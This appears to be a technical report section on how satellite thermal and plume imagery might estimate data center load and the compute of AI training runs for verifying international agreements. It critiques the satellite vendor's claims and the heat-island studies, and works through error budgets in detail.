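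Vapor above cooling towers is a second sign that a building is running. On March 5, 2026, an image of the Huawei site showed vapor above some of Building 1's towers but none above Building 4's, where a crane was still at work. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet fully operational. By May 12, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so it started during those ten weeks. For Colossus 2, the images before and after the first start-up were about six weeks apart.

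Installed cooling alone does not show that a data center has started operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW hall in Vineland whose rooftop cooling units were in place but uniformly cold in thermal drone images. The company, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the hall was not running, although its reported start date was October 2025.

After start-up, the visible equipment barely changes. A hall has the same chillers at 30 percent load as at 100, and its fans may be turning at both. Epoch AI says its ranking shows capacity, not actual draw, but people easily confuse the two. Jacobs, for example, wrote that Meta's Prometheus site "draws roughly 691 megawatts", apparently repeating an estimate of its capacity. There are also few images to work from. Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2 lists only five high-resolution images, too few to show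 whether the site ran steadily for a month.

### Which power-plant methods would work

Sites with evaporative towers, such as Google's in Omaha, are the best candidates for the tower heat balance. Sharp images already show the number and size of the fans, but the exhaust temperature and fan speed are still unknown. Unlike the gas plant, a data center is unlikely to run all its fans at one fixed speed.

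Software trained on vapor plumes might also work at such sites in cold weather, but it would first need training on data centers with known loads. Until then, a plume above a data center shows little more than that the cooling towers are running.

Sites cooled by dry air produce no vapor plume at any load. They include some of the largest AI data centers, such as Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Their heat balance is simpler because the analyst can ignore humidity, but the analyst would still have to guess the airflow. If the air warms by 10 °C, an error of 1 °C in that figure would change the calculated heat by about 10 percent.

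## What satellite temperature measurements of data centers have shown

Most thermal satellites have pixels too large to separate a data center's cooling equipment from the roof and ground beside it. SatVu is the main commercial source of sharper images. Academic studies have used coarser images, mostly to test whether data centers warm the surrounding land. Their results conflict, for reasons that matter to anyone trying to measure load.

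### A bitcoin mine in Texas

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with 3.5 m pixels, of a bitcoin-mining company's data center in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin-mining chips repeat one simple calculation to earn digital currency, but they turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. SatVu did not name the site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale. That mine would draw about three quarters as much power as Epoch AI estimates for the computers at Colossus 2.

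SatVu says the heat patterns across the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly show which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. This is believable, because a running chiller warms its own casing and a large unit covers several of the image's pixels. The company also says the patterns show how energy use shifts over time, but that would take more than one image.

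A bitcoin mine is probably an easy case because its machines tend to run at full power or not at all, so whole rows of cooling equipment are either hot or cold. An AI data center at part load may keep every cooling unit running, so the image would have to show how warm each one was.

SatVu's announcement includes no temperatures, no estimate in megawatts and no comparison with metered electricity use. It also doesn't give the date of the image, and anyone checking the image against the mine's electricity records would need the day and hour. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, whose camera failed in December 2023. The image was therefore about two years old or more when SatVu presented it as showing "near-real-time activity".

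A proper test would not be hard to design, because bitcoin mines can shut down within minutes when electricity is expensive. SatVu could photograph one on two similar nights, once running and once shut down. Images at a few loads in between, matched to meter readings, would calibrate the measurements. Those readings are hard to get. Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) reports that data center operators rarely release their electricity use, which is why Guidi and colleagues had to start from floor area and maximum permitted power.

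### Transformers as a possible signal

The substations SatVu mentions deserve more attention than the chillers, because a transformer's heat depends more simply on load. A transformer changes the voltage of the electricity entering a site and loses a little of the power as heat. Part of this loss is constant whenever the transformer is connected, and the rest, in the windings, rises with the square of the current.

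Suppose a transformer carrying 100 MW loses 0.1 MW regardless of load and another 0.4 MW that varies with the square of the load. If the load drops by 20 percent, the total loss falls from 0.5 MW to 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8², or about 0.36 MW. The transformer's heat has then fallen by nearly 30 percent, whereas the heat from the cooling system would fall by only about 20 percent.

A large transformer's temperature also depends on its cooling fans and, like a roof's, on sun and wind. Operators install spare transformers too, and two that share the load of one will each run much cooler. The half a megawatt of heat from a transformer is very little compared with the 100 MW leaving through the cooling system, although it comes from a compact object. A transformer holds many tonnes of oil that take hours to warm up, so its temperature would reflect the load over the past few hours, which is an advantage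 when images are rare. Only a comparison with metered load could establish whether load can be estimated this way at 3.5 m resolution.

### Refineries and the claims for HotSat-2

SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 and released its first images of energy sites on May 7. According to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, the company said the images showed a Cuban plant refining domestic crude oil, reduced activity at India's Jamnagar refinery during the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and continuous production at the Gorgon gas plant in Australia.

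These are SatVu's own readings of its images, and the Developments Today account gives no figure for the reduction at Jamnagar. The timing also weakens the case as a test, because anyone who knew that tankers were struggling to get through the strait would have expected a large Indian refinery to slow down. The image would be better evidence if an analyst had estimated the refinery's activity from it without knowing the news, then compared the estimate with the refinery's records. Refineries are also easier targets than data centers because they have furnaces and flares.

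SatVu sells a similar service for data centers. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that thermal images can show when a site goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement. This is its most credible claim, because the equipment goes from releasing no heat to releasing tens of megawatts. One image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for a whole campus, so it could also show that only one of several buildings had started.

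Some of SatVu's other claims are weaker. It offers oversight around the clock "regardless of weather", but clouds block thermal infrared. The company had no working satellite in orbit when it published this in January 2026, though it plans a constellation that can revisit a site 20 times a day. It also suggests that investors could compare sites and identify a campus that is "running hotter (less efficient)". But a campus might also be hotter because it is busier, its fans are running slower, or the day is warmer.

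### The Cambridge-led preprint

Most public debate about data centers and temperature has been about the land around them. In March 2026, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues estimated in *The data heat island effect* that the land surface warms by about 2 °C on average after an AI data center starts operating. The name refers to the urban heat island, the well-documented tendency of cities to be warmer than the countryside. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

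The researchers started from a database of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 that lay outside dense urban areas, to avoid confusing their heat with a city's. They took land surface temperatures for 2004 to 2024 from MODIS, a NASA instrument, on a 500 m grid that others had reconstructed to fill in missing data. They averaged the temperatures by month and removed seasonal effects and outliers, which left 6,733 data points. For each site they then calculated

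temperature rise = temperature in a given month − average temperature over the previous k months.

With k set to 60 months, the temperature rise averaged 2.07 °C and ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The same calculation at greater distances gave an average rise of 1 °C out to 4.5 km and traces of warming out to 10 km. By the study's estimate, more than 340 million people live within 10 km of the data centers.

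This design compares each site only with its own past, not with sites that have no data centers, so the result includes the effects of anything else that changed at the site at about the same time. It also combines day and night temperatures, which obscures the main evidence of whether the warmth comes from the sun or from machines.

Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, adds that most of the sites are facilities of about 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom, despite what the preprint's title suggests. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and so depends on the industry, but the point about size is easy to believe, since Guidi and colleagues found only 403 very large data centers in the United States.

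### Two oddities in the preprint's results

The first oddity is that the smallest rise was 0.3 °C, which implies that none of the sites was cooler than its own average when it opened. Monthly land surface temperatures commonly vary by a degree or more from one year to the next with cloud, rain and wind, so among thousands of sites some should have opened in an unusually cool month. None did, which suggests that the filtering or averaging of the data affected the result.

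The other objection concerns timing. In the month of opening, temperatures were 2.03 °C above the average of the previous 12 months and 2.12 °C above the average of the previous 120. Because the two figures are so close, nearly all the warming must have arrived in the opening month. Judge objects that operators power up data centers gradually, so heat from the data centers could not have caused an abrupt jump.

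Construction does not explain an abrupt jump well either. A building takes many months to put up, so its effect should already have raised the average for the year before opening, making the first figure clearly smaller than the second. A comment on a critique by the writer Andy Masley suggests that the satellite mainly measures the roof, which goes on late. But crews need a roof before they can install most of the electrical equipment, and that installation usually takes months. Opening dates for thousands of sites are also unlikely to be accurate to the month, and errors in the dates would make a real jump look gradual. The sharp step is therefore a reason to suspect the data processing, although only a reanalysis of the data could confirm it.

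### Heat per square meter

A simple calculation shows that the servers could not have produced the reported warming over such large areas. A facility's heat has to be spread over the area that it supposedly warms:

| Area receiving 100 MW | Size | Heat per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of 10 km radius | 314 km² | 0.3 watts |
| Circle of 4.5 km radius | 64 km² | 1.6 watts |
| One 500 m grid cell | 25 hectares | 400 watts |
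| Cooling equipment covering one hectare | 0.01 km² | 10,000 watts |

The midday sun delivers several hundred watts per square meter, and up to about 1,000 under a clear summer sky. Within 10 km of the site, the data center adds less than a thousandth of that. A site of 10 to 20 MW adds a tenth to a fifth of what this data center adds.

The heat needed for the reported warming can be estimated from how much more a surface radiates as it warms, which is about 5 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius at everyday temperatures. Keeping 64 square kilometers 1 °C warmer would therefore take about 320 MW, or 16 to 32 times what a site of 10 to 20 MW releases. This is a rough figure, because warmer air would radiate some of the heat back to the ground, while wind would carry more of it away. The comparison also assumes that all the site's waste heat reaches the ground, but nearly all of it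 leaves in air that rises and mixes.

The preprint's regional examples are even harder to reconcile with this calculation. The researchers mention that Aragón, a Spanish region with many data centers, has had about 2 °C of anomalous warming, and suggest that their results could help explain such trends. At 5 watts per square meter per degree, warming all of Aragón's nearly 48,000 square kilometers by 2 °C would take roughly 480,000 MW, about the average electricity consumption of the United States.

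Changes to the land have a much stronger effect. Crops use part of the sunlight they absorb to evaporate water, and asphalt does not. If the loss of evaporation leaves the surface with an extra 100 watts per square meter, and the surface loses about 15 watts per square meter for each degree above the air temperature, as Portsmouth's roofs did in Bernstein's calculation, it will be almost 7 °C warmer. Judge thinks concrete roofs and car parks are enough to explain the 2 °C. Futurism's *Hot Commodity* reports that Masley made a similar argument about sunlight on the buildings, partly with an AI model's help. Neither argument explains why the warming would extend for kilometers, but data centers tend to go up where developers are also building warehouses and roads, which would explain it.

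### The Tokyo study

In November 2026, *Environmental Research Letters* published a peer-reviewed study of 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. Harper (2026) summarizes it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. The researchers used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare operating sites with control sites, and analyzed day and night separately. The sites are in two clusters, Inzai and Tama, according to a Townhall opinion piece, *Another False Claim About AI Data Centers Just Fell Apart* (2026).

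Control sites remove changes that affect the whole area. Suppose a field is at 30 °C before construction and the finished roof is at 29 °C afterwards, while comparable fields nearby go from 30 to 31 °C because the later summers were hotter. The effect of the data center is then

(29 − 30) − (31 − 30) = −2 °C.

A comparison of the site with its own past would have given only 1 °C of cooling.

The study found that the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day after a data center opened. The researchers attribute this to pale roofs, which reflect more sunlight than the cropland and open fields they replaced. At night, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the warming across each cluster, over several kilometers, was under 0.3 °C. Night-time warming did occur around data centers in dry and continental climates, but it began during construction, before the servers were installed,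 and it matched the warming around ordinary commercial buildings such as warehouses. The researchers calculated that the warming reported earlier would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release, which is consistent with the rough figure above.

Reflected sunlight explains the daytime cooling better than a measurement error from low roof emissivity does. A new roof often has a lower emissivity than the vegetation it replaces, and by Zhang and von Hippel's figures a difference of less than 3 percent could account for all of the cooling. But such a roof would also look colder at night, and the nighttime change was negligible, so emissivity is the weaker explanation unless real warming happened to cancel the error.

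The evidence for the cooling is narrower than the number of sites suggests. Head Topics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, an openly partisan article, reports that the strongest analysis covers a single facility whose construction and operating periods were clearly separate, and that the range of 1.8 to 2.2 °C comes from comparing that facility with several reference areas. It puts the cluster's night-time warming at about 0.20 °C, mostly early in the night, when pavements and walls are still releasing heat absorbed during the day. A dark roof, or a site that replaced forest, could well give a different result from a pale roof on a field.

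### Interests and replies

Jiawei Jing, lead author on the Tokyo study, works for the Makuhari Development Corporation. It is unclear from Harper's summary whether the company has a stake in data centers, and readers would need to know this before relying heavily on the study. Marinoni lists Glitch Analytics, a company, alongside his post at Cambridge, and the remedies recommended in the preprint include power-management methods he helped develop. The energy calculation does not depend on trusting either side, since it needs only a facility's power and the size of the area.

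In October 2026, a few weeks before the Tokyo study came out, Marinoni defended his findings in an interview quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Data center e IA scaldano il suolo*. He said the pattern was systematic across thousands of sites and not an isolated anomaly at one plant. That consistency rules out explanations such as a single unusual location, but not a cause that all the sites share, and nearly all of them involved putting a large building on open land.

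### Air temperatures in Phoenix

Land surface temperature is a poor guide to air temperature. Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard*, explain that on a clear day some city surfaces are 20 to 30 °C hotter than the air, while at night the surface is often slightly cooler. The two can therefore change differently. For example, a data center can warm the air downwind while its pale roof lowers the surface temperature.

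Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how the university's researchers measured air temperature directly around four data centers in the Phoenix area, ranging from a 36 MW building in Mesa to a 169 MW campus in Chandler. Between June 18 and October 25, 2025, they drove cars fitted with fast-response temperature sensors around the sites. Several cars drove at the same time, some upwind and some downwind, so changes in the weather affected both sets of readings equally.

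Air downwind of data centers in Phoenix was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The warming was detectable about 500 m from the edge of a site. Air leaving the cooling equipment was 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings. The downwind warming roughly fits the Tokyo researchers' view that concentrated cooling vents can warm the air by up to 1 °C within a few hundred meters in dry climates, though the highest Phoenix reading was more than twice that.

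A measurement of this kind could in principle give the load, by the same logic as the cross-sectional flux method for nitrogen dioxide. The heat carried past a line downwind is

heat = 1.2 × wind speed × width × depth × warming,

in kilowatts, where 1.2 is the heat in kilojoules needed to warm a cubic meter of air by 1 °C and the other quantities are in meters, seconds and degrees. If the warm air forms a layer 500 m wide and 50 m deep, and the wind blows at 3 m per second, 100 MW warms it by about 1.1 °C. A result near 1 °C is therefore about what a site of this size should produce.

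A car measures air temperature at only one height. If the layer of warm air were 100 m deep instead of 50 m, the same reading would imply twice the load. To find the depth, the team would need sensors on a mast or a drone and permission to work within a few hundred meters of the site. Satellites that measure land surface temperature cannot replace these sensors because they record the temperature of the roof and the ground beneath the warm air.

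### What a load measurement would need

The heat-island studies were not designed to measure load, but their problems are the ones that an analyst trying to do so would meet. Pixel size is the most obvious. Suppose the cooling equipment covers one hectare and its surfaces are 20 °C warmer than the surroundings at full load. If the airflow stays the same and the load drops to 80 percent, they will be 16 °C warmer. The change that a satellite records depends on how much other ground shares the pixel:

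| Pixel | Share filled by the equipment | Warming at full load | Change when load drops to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m, as in the Cambridge-led preprint | 4 percent | 0.8 °C | 0.16 °C |
| 100 m (Landsat), equipment split evenly over four pixels | 25 percent | 5 °C | 1 °C |
| 3.5 m (HotSat-2) | 100 percent, in about 800 pixels | 20 °C | 4 °C |

Errors in satellite temperatures are often larger than these changes. Zhan and colleagues put them at 3 to 5 °C or more over cities, where the software's assumptions about emissivity often come from natural surfaces. *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates the temperatures of city surfaces, gives about 3 °C for Landsat. Comparing images of the same site at different times cancels much of this error, but only if the images come from similar angles, because Zhan and colleagues note that the measured temperature of a built-up area depends on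 the viewing direction. A satellite directly overhead would record the fans of a dry cooler, whereas one off to the side would record more of its casing.

As with enrichment plants, night images would remove most of the sun's effect. The hours before dawn are better than the evening, because buildings take time to lose the heat of the day. Landsat takes images mainly by day. ECOSTRESS, a thermal instrument on the International Space Station, passes at varying hours and has 70 m pixels and a four-day revisit, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). It could show whether a large cooling yard is warm at night, but could not distinguish the individual cooling units. HotSat-2, which can also take images at night, would distinguish them.

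An analyst also needs a baseline, ideally taken after the building is finished and before the computers start. Such a baseline already includes the effects of the roof, the pavement and the lost vegetation, so later changes are more likely to come from the machines. The Cambridge-led preprint instead used an average of the five years before opening, which for most sites would largely reflect the field that was there before construction. Bernstein had no baseline from the finished but idle building for Portsmouth. The period for taking one may be short. At Colossus 2, the images before and after the first start-up were about six weeks apart, and cloud could easily cover a site on every satellite pass in that time.

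A baseline shows whether a site is running. To estimate how hard, the analyst needs at least one more image from a time when the load is known:

load = known load × (warmth now − idle warmth) / (warmth at known load − idle warmth).

A data center's load can be estimated from how much warmer its equipment is than the outside air on nights with similar weather. If the equipment is 2 °C warmer than the air when idle and 22 °C warmer at 100 MW, a difference of 16 °C implies 70 MW, provided the airflow has not changed. If the operator has slowed the fans so that they move 30 percent less air, the heat is closer to 49 MW. The known load needed to calibrate the estimate would have to come from the operator, a utility or an inspector with access to the meters.

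## Turning single images into an average over weeks

Even a well-calibrated thermal image shows a data center's load only at the moment the satellite passes. A training run lasts weeks to months, so an analyst has to estimate the average load from the clear images taken during that time. More images reduce some errors in that estimate but not others.

### How many usable images a month provides

Each Landsat satellite images a strip 185 km wide and repeats its track every 16 days. Each Sentinel-2 satellite covers a 290 km strip and repeats its track every 10 days. Li and Chen (2020), in *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data*, modeled these orbits to find the average time between passes over each point on land. The global median was 8 days for the two Landsats, 3.7 days for the two Sentinel-2s and 2.3 days for all four.

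Clouds make many of these passes useless. Li and Chen counted the clear views that Landsat 8 had of three places in 2018:

- 43 of 46 passes in the Algerian Sahara
- 16 of 44 in southern Sweden
- 9 of 23 in the Brazilian Amazon

The Algerian and Swedish sites had about twice as many passes as the Brazilian one because they lie where the strips from neighboring tracks overlap.

The table below shows the number of passes multiplied by the share that were clear in Algeria (93 percent) and Sweden (36 percent). The Landsat figures are calculated as if there were no overlap. The table also includes PlanetScope, which passes daily.

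| Satellites | Dry site, 30 days | Dry site, 90 days | Cloudy site, 30 days | Cloudy site, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Landsat | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Two Landsats | 4 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Two Sentinel-2s | 8 | 23 | 3 | 9 |
| All four | 12 | 37 | 5 | 14 |
| PlanetScope | 28 | 84 | 11 | 33 |

Of these satellites, only the Landsats record thermal infrared, so an analyst who needs temperatures would get about one clear image a month at the cloudy site. If each pass had an independent 36 percent chance of being clear, about one month in five would have no usable Landsat image. The true share is probably higher, because cloudy weather tends to last for days. Even at the Algerian desert site, each of Landsat 8's three cloudy passes left 16 days between clear images.

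Most places are closer to the cloudy example than the dry one. *Towards seamless global 30 meter terrestrial monitoring*, a study of the same four satellites in 2022, found a global average of 69 cloud-free observations a year after strict quality checks, or about six in 30 days. Some places are cloudier than the Swedish site. Ogunbadewa's *Investigating availability of cloud free images with cloud masks* found an average of five cloud-free days a month at two places in northwest England, and only one in the worst month. With a sixth of days clear, all four satellites would provide about two clear images a month.

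*Global overview of cloud-, snow-, and shade-free Landsat (1982-2024) and Sentinel-2* is a public dataset that lists, day by day, whether the satellites had a clear view of each of 475,150 points around the world. Checking the point nearest a site would show in advance whether the satellites see it clearly often enough to make it worth monitoring this way.

A satellite that can tilt its camera can image a site sooner, but clouds are more likely to block its view because a slanted line of sight passes through more of the cloud layer than a vertical one. Slawik, Adelizzi and Koretsky (2019), writing about infrared sensors on aircraft, note that the chance of an unobstructed view depends on the viewing angle, place and season.

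### Partly cloudy and filled-in images

Some images that pass the cloud checks are still affected by cloud. In *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, Alfouly, Halilovic and colleagues (2026) explain that thin cloud blocks part of the ground's thermal radiation and that cloud shadows cool the ground. Because both effects make a site look colder than it would on a clear day, averaging more images doesn't cancel them.

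Alfouly and colleagues trained a neural network to fill the gaps that clouds leave in Landsat temperature images of Bavaria. The network uses the cloud-free parts of each image, radar images, which clouds do not block, and maps of land use, vegetation and terrain. For the middle half of the test scenes, the typical error was between 0.8 and 1.8 °C.

Filling in missing pixels with a neural network is useful for mapping heat in cities, but it would mislead estimates of load. None of the network's inputs measures how much power a facility is drawing that day, so a filled-in pixel over a cooling yard shows roughly what the network would predict for such a place. Counting filled-in images as observations would overstate the evidence and make the load look steadier than the actual observations show.

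### What a handful of snapshots can show

Suppose for now that each image shows without error whether a site is at full load. If the site is at full load for a share p of the time and the images come at random moments, the chance that all n images show full load is pⁿ. If nine images all do, the site could still have been at full load only 72 percent of the time, because 0.72⁹ is about 5 percent. The lowest share that is still reasonably plausible is therefore

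p = 0.05^(1/n).

With all four satellites, this gives a lower bound on the share of time a site was running of 55 percent from the five images in a cloudy month and 78 percent from the twelve in a dry one. Over 90 days, the bound rises to 81 percent at the cloudy site and 92 percent at the dry one. So even if all five images from a cloudy month were read correctly and showed the site running, they would not rule out that it stood idle for two weeks in every five.

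A varying load is harder to average than a steady one. If a site alternates irregularly between full load and zero, spending half its time at each, the average of nine perfect snapshots would typically be off by about 17 percentage points. If it runs steadily at 50 percent, one perfect snapshot is enough, but the analyst would not know in advance that the load was steady.

The satellites in the table all pass in the morning, so their images sample only that part of the day. A data center that answers users' queries might run at 95 percent load for twelve hours around the working day and at 50 percent for the other twelve, an average of 72.5 percent. Every morning image would show 95 percent, and so would the average of a hundred such images.

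Clear mornings may also be unrepresentative. In a country with many solar farms, coal plants probably generate less on sunny mornings than on cloudy ones, so clear images would understate their average output. At a data center cooled by chillers, clear images could overstate average power use, because clear summer days are often hot and the compressors then draw more power.

### Random error and shared error

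Errors that differ from one image to the next partly cancel in an average, but errors that all the images share remain. Yadav, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *An Error Model for Evaluating the Accuracy of Satellite-Based XCO2 Products*, put this into a formula while comparing satellite measurements of carbon dioxide with readings from ground stations. If r is the random error of one measurement and s is the shared error, the error of an average of n measurements is

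√(s² + r²/n).

In one carbon dioxide product over land, r² was only 0.365 times s², so nine measurements were enough to bring the total error within 2 percent of its minimum.

Measurements taken on the same day can share an error that differs from day to day. Yadav and colleagues separate a bias specific to each ground station from an error that affects all the measurements of one satellite pass. Averaging more measurements from the same pass reduces neither, while averaging over many days reduces the pass error but not the station bias. The same probably applies to estimates of a facility's activity. Averaging over weeks would reduce the error from a wrong humidity reading, which affects one day's images, but not the error from a wrong figure for the site's capacity, which affects all of them.

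The power-plant results allow a rough estimate of the two kinds of error. For plants with natural-draft cooling towers, *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* reports an error of about 0.21 in capacity factor for a single image and about 0.15 for a 30-day average. The training set had about 11 usable images per tower plant per month. Suppose, a little cautiously, that each average rests on nine images. If their errors were independent, the average would be off by only 0.21/√9, or 0.07. The gap between 0.07 and 0.15 suggests a shared error of about

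√(0.15² − 0.07²) ≈ 0.13.

This is only a rough reading, because the two reported errors measure different targets. The first compares an image with the plant's output at that moment, and the second compares an estimate with the average over the month. Two corrections pull in opposite directions:

- A plant's output changes during the month, so nine perfect snapshots would still miss the true average. The spread of capacity factors is 0.34 for single moments and 0.27 for 30-day averages, which implies a variation within the month of about 0.2. Allowing for this lowers the shared error to about 0.11.
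- The single-image error of 0.21 already includes the shared error. Separating the two gives a random error of about 0.16 per image and a shared error of about 0.14.

The 30-day model also uses images from up to six months earlier, which blurs the comparison further. The shared error is probably somewhere between 0.11 and 0.14. With the higher value, the error falls with the number of images like this:

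| Images | Error if all of it were random | Error with a shared part of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 27 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The study's annual errors, at 0.12 to 0.24, fit this reading, because independent monthly errors would have averaged out to about 0.04.

According to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, the random error of a single satellite pass measuring nitrogen dioxide can exceed 50 percent, mostly because of the wind. Averaging brought the error below 20 percent but did not remove a low bias, which the researchers had to correct with stack monitors.

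For a data center, the largest error shared by all the images could be in the capacity figure. Suppose Epoch AI's cooling method estimates a site's capacity at 200 MW, and an analyst measures its average draw at exactly 140 MW. Given the method's usual error, the site could still be running at anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of capacity. Another month of images would not narrow that range.

### Telling 95 percent load from 60 percent

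Nobody seems to have published comparable errors for data centers, so the power-plant figures have to stand in for them. Errors for data centers are probably larger, since many large data centers have no vapor plume and their capacity is less certain.

Suppose a 30-day estimate puts a site at 95 percent load, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a site with a true load of 60 percent would produce an estimate that high only about 1 percent of the time, because 95 is about 2.3 standard errors above 60. A site at 80 percent, one standard error below the estimate, would do so about 16 percent of the time. The estimate is therefore fairly good evidence against 60 percent and weak evidence against 80.

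If the analyst has to decide between two possible loads, the natural rule is to pick whichever is closer to the estimate. To choose between 95 and 60 percent, the dividing line is 77.5 percent. This table shows how often the rule would give the wrong answer:

| Choice | One month (error 0.15) | Three months, with shared error (0.14) | Three months, if all errors were random (0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
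| 95 or 60 percent | 12 percent | 11 percent | 2 percent |
| 95 or 80 percent | 31 percent | 30 percent | 19 percent |

Guessing would be wrong half the time. Two more months of images would barely improve on the first month, because most of the remaining error is the same from month to month. The last column shows what an analyst would wrongly claim by treating each month as an independent measurement.

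The single-month figures somewhat overstate how well the method separates the two plants. The trained model pulls its estimates toward the average plant, so plants running at 95 and 60 percent would get average estimates of about 80 and 55 percent. Individual estimates would vary around those averages by about 12 percentage points, putting the plants 2.0 standard errors apart instead of 2.3. At tower plants outside the training set, the 30-day error was 20 percentage points, so the gap between 95 and 60 percent would be only about 1.75 standard errors.

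Errors of this size matter more when full load is rare. Suppose an analyst watches 100 sites, ten running at 95 percent load and ninety at 60 percent. With a 12 percent error rate, the rule would correctly flag about nine of the ten, but it would also flag about eleven of the ninety, so more than half of the flagged sites would not be at full load. The estimates could still help an inspector decide where to look first, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that any one site is running at full load.

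### Reducing the shared error

Comparing a site with a metered month of its own would help the most, because it cancels any bias common to both months. With a random error of 0.16 per image and nine images in each month, the difference between the two estimates would have an error of

0.16 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.075.

That is half the original error. A site at 95 percent would then be two standard errors from 80 percent, and the rule would choose wrongly between them about 16 percent of the time instead of 31. Adding more images would also help again, because little shared error would remain.

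The bias cancels only if it is the same in both months. If a shared error of 0.05 remained, the total error would rise to about 0.09. A January reference may be a poor guide to July, when plumes are smaller and roofs are hotter. A site that adds chillers or changes its fan settings would need a new reference. The reference also works best at a load close to the one being estimated, because many errors change with load.

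Borrowing a correction from other sites is less effective. At the power plants used for calibration in the nitrogen dioxide research, a site's own correction differed from the average by up to a fifth.

Night images would reduce the error from the fixed hour. For the data center that runs at 95 percent by day and 50 percent by night, combining morning images with an equal number from after midnight would give the correct average of 72.5 percent. If the two sets agreed, that would be evidence of a steady load. Night images are scarce, however. Li and Chen note that Landsat 8 takes few, mainly of volcanoes and islands, and HotSat-2 takes them only when ordered. Two fixed hours could also miss an evening peak, so a satellite that passes over at varying times of day would be better still.

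Combining different signals reduces error more when their errors are independent. Averaging two methods that each have an error of 0.15 would give an error of about 0.11, or 0.13 if half of each method's error variance were common to both. The vapor-plume study's two-to-one weighting of towers over scrubbers is close to the best ratio for independent errors, about 1.7 to 1. But both estimates come from the same morning images and depend on the same database of plants, so combining them probably helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

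The best additional signal would share as few sources of error as possible with the first. A thermal image and a plume image share three if they show the same cooling tower, were taken on the same morning, and are converted to a load with the same capacity figure. Where a site burns gas for its own power, gas delivery records would be a much better check on either image, because they cover every hour of the day.

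## Whether sustained full load can be seen, and whether it would reveal AI training

To conclude from satellite images that a data center spent three months training an AI model, an analyst would have to show that the site was running, that it stayed near full load for most of that time, and that the load was a training run rather than other work. Thermal images can probably show that a large site has started up, but the errors at power plants suggest that even three months of images could not reliably tell 95 percent load from 80. None of the signals covered so far depends on what the chips are computing.

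Several proposed agreements would limit the computation that goes into a model, so the analyst would also have to convert megawatts into arithmetic operations.

### From megawatts to operations

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. A training run achieves only part of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of peak speed that the run achieves is its realized efficiency. The total is then

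operations = (average power / power per H100-equivalent) × 10¹⁵ per second × time × realized efficiency.

The chip draws up to 700 W, and its share of the server, network and cooling brings the total to roughly 1 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI agreements, equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. At 1 kW, a site that draws 100 MW has 100,000 H100-equivalents at work. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at a realized efficiency of 35 percent the site would perform

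100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

The 35 percent is an assumption that an outsider has no good way to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable efficiency as an open problem, even for a known workload on a known cluster.

This table shows how far an error in each quantity would move the result:

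| Quantity | Range | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 15 percent either way, as for 30-day estimates at power plants | 2.3 to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Length of the run | Two weeks either way, because clear images are rare | 2.3 to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Site capacity | A factor of 1.4 either way, the usual error of Epoch AI's cooling method | 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Realized efficiency | 25 to 50 percent (assumed) | 1.9 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
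| Power per H100-equivalent | A factor of 1.6 either way | 1.7 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

The last row is the largest. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so the row covers a one-year error in the analyst's estimate of the chips' age. A two-year error would put the result off by a factor of 2.6.

If the five errors are independent, their logarithms add in quadrature, and the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2 either way, or roughly 1.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Without the load error, the factor would still round to 2.0. So even a perfect remote measurement of load would hardly improve an estimate of computation unless the analyst also knew more about the chips.

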